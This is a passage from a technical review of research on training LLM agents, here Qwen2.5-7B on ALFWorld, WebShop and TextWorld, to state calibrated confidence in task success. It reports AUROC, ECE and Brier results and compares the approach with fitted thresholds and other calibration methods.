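These rewards compare confidence with the correctness of one final answer. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained an agent to state, with every action, the chance that the whole task will succeed. The Brier reward scores each stated confidence against the attempt's final outcome.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA on ALFWorld, the simulated shop WebShop, and TextWorld, another collection of text games. In the offline version, the agent trained on steps from recorded attempts, with one attempt per game. It earned rewards for choosing the same action as in the recording, writing its confidence in the required format, and stating a confidence close to the outcome. Hathidara trained a separate model for each environment.

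The table gives AUROCs for using one step of a new recording to predict whether the attempt succeeded. Token entropy is the model's average uncertainty about its next token, and low entropy counts as high confidence.

| | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 1,068 | 943 | 1,066 |
| Recorded games | 200 | 200 | 372 |
| Stated confidence before training | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
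| Stated confidence after training | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Step number and output length only | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Token entropy before training | 0.741 | 0.667 | 0.806 |
| Token entropy after training | 0.660 | 0.399 | 0.430 |

With about 1,000 training steps, the model's stated confidence went from near chance to useful for predicting success. The 10% of steps with the highest confidence came from successful attempts about 4.3 times as often as the average step, compared with 1.1 to 1.6 times before training.

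Part of the gain came from the agent learning to state its confidence at all. When the untrained agent left it out, Hathidara counted it as 50%, which pulls AUROC towards 0.5. On the steps where the untrained agent did state its confidence, its AUROC was 0.610 on ALFWorld and 0.619 on TextWorld. Measured from these scores, the gains from training are about 0.07 and 0.10 instead of 0.16 and 0.14. The WebShop figure is uncertain because the test contained only about 20 successful steps.

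On ALFWorld and TextWorld, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output predicted success better than the trained confidence did. Lin and colleagues found the same weakness in untrained agents. But training did add information beyond step number and length. After Hathidara removed the part of the confidence that those two could explain, the AUROCs were 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811, while the untrained agent's confidence was near chance after the same adjustment.

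Before training, token entropy predicted success better than stated confidence in all three environments, and on ALFWorld it even beat the trained model's stated confidence. Someone with access to token probabilities could have used an entropy threshold to decide when to ask for help, without changing the model. Training ruined this signal by making the model surer of nearly everything it wrote, which reduced average entropy about sixfold. On TextWorld and WebShop, low entropy became a sign of failure, so a threshold fitted before training would have sent the wrong steps for help.

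The form of the confidence reward mattered little for ranking. On WebShop, six versions reached AUROCs between 0.820 and 0.882, with overlapping error ranges. One was the absolute difference, which encourages exaggerated confidence but can still rank answers correctly. Training on the task alone reached only 0.559. The training algorithm mattered more. With the same reward, GRPO scored 0.613 and 0.676 in two runs, while RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group, scored 0.801 and 0.876. Trying only one configuration could easily give a misleadingly poor result.

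### Training on live attempts

In the online version, the agent learned from its own attempts at ALFWorld tasks. It trained for 120 rounds, making six attempts at each of four tasks per round, or 2,880 attempts in total, on a pool of 45 tasks. This method needs few tasks, but it requires an environment that can restart them and judge the outcome automatically. Hathidara compared four variants of the reward on 128 new tasks.

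| | Before training | After, four variants |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 20.1% | 18.9–20.3% |
| ECE, all steps | 0.419 | 0.053–0.115 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.044–0.054 |
| Brier score, first three steps | 0.229 | 0.137–0.157 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Success in the most confident 10% of early steps | 49% | 56–66% |

Task success didn't fall. A control that rewarded only the format of the stated confidence improved neither calibration nor the success rate of the most confident steps, so the gains came from the confidence reward.

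As Hathidara acknowledges, much of the fall in ECE reflects the agent learning that it usually fails. Only 5.7% of the untrained agent's steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts have more steps. Stating 5.7% every time would give a Brier score of 0.054, about as good as the trained agents' scores. In the first three steps, where about 20% of steps belong to successful attempts, stating 20% every time would score 0.16, and the trained agents did slightly better.

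Two variants still had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.115, and their reward can explain most of this error. The reward included a small bonus, 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), for keeping the stated confidence c away from 0% and 100%. With this bonus, the expected reward is highest when the agent states (p + 0.2)/1.4 rather than its true chance of success, p. An agent with no chance of success would maximize its reward by stating 14%. These two variants stated about 16% on average, roughly 11 points too high. Two variants that instead rewarded confidence for differing from the group's average had an ECE near 0.05.

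The agents mostly learned which tasks they would fail. For confidence stated before any feedback from the game, AUROC rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700 after training. But when Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, training did not reliably improve AUROC over the first three steps, which was 0.606 before training and between 0.585 and 0.661 after. This is because when all six attempts at a task fail, the reward lowers the agent's confidence on that task but provides no information for distinguishing a promising attempt from a poor one.

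Recognising a hard task early helps an operator decide whether to give it to a person, but deciding whether to abandon an attempt and start again requires telling good attempts from bad ones. Even the choice of tasks improved less than the AUROCs suggest. If the agent attempted only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence, it completed 36% of them before training and 35% to 36% after it. The gain was concentrated in the steps with the very highest confidence.

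Results were more hopeful on TextWorld, where AUROC within the same task improved by 0.265 at the first step and 0.070 over the first three steps, but didn't improve over the whole attempt. A separate control couldn't show whether the early gain came from the confidence reward or from writing the number more consistently. On WebShop, the agents succeeded in fewer than 2% of attempts, too few to judge. Each online variant had only one training run, so the differences between them may not repeat.

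### Training compared with a fitted threshold

The methods differ most in the data they need and in what they change. In the table, the effect on task success refers to the agent's own answers, before any tool or person replaces them.

| Method | Data used | Access to weights | New tasks | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted threshold or Platt scaling | A few hundred labelled answers | Not needed, if a score is available | Needs new labels | Unchanged |
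| Separate estimator (Kapoor and colleagues) | About 1,000 graded answers, perhaps more for scaling | Only for the estimator | Worked on new subjects, less well on new formats | Unchanged |
| RLCR (Damani and colleagues) | 15,000 to 20,000 questions, 32 responses each | Needed | Best of the methods tested, but ECE of 0.21 | About the same; fell by up to 21 points in search agents |
| MSCR (*The Confidence Dichotomy*) | Questions from two large datasets | Needed | ECE of 0.11 to 0.19 | Between 0.7 points lower and 8.2 higher |
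| Outcome reward (Hathidara) | About 1,000 recorded steps, or 2,880 live attempts | Needed | Not tested across environments | Unchanged on ALFWorld |

Steps from the same game share an outcome, so Hathidara's 1,000 steps provide fewer than 1,000 independent labels. Counted by attempt, the offline training used 200 to 372 labels, which a builder with a small dataset could collect. The small predictors fitted to whole trajectories need about as many labelled attempts and leave the agent unchanged. No experiment here compares the two methods on the same attempts.

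With a few hundred labels, the easiest first test is whether an existing score, such as token probability or disagreement between samples, already ranks the agent's answers well. If one does, a fitted threshold may be all the agent needs, as the ALFWorld entropy result suggests. Training can help more when every available score ranks poorly, or when the agent will face new kinds of questions without labels.

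A builder can also combine training with a threshold, as long as they set the threshold again after training. *Towards Agents That Know When They Don't Know* describes an agent that summarises biomedical data from several tables. The training reward includes the uncertainty of the agent's summaries, and the trained agent also uses uncertainty to filter its output. On one dataset, correct and useful claims per summary rose from 3.0 to 8.4, though this figure doesn't separate the benefit of training from that of the filter.
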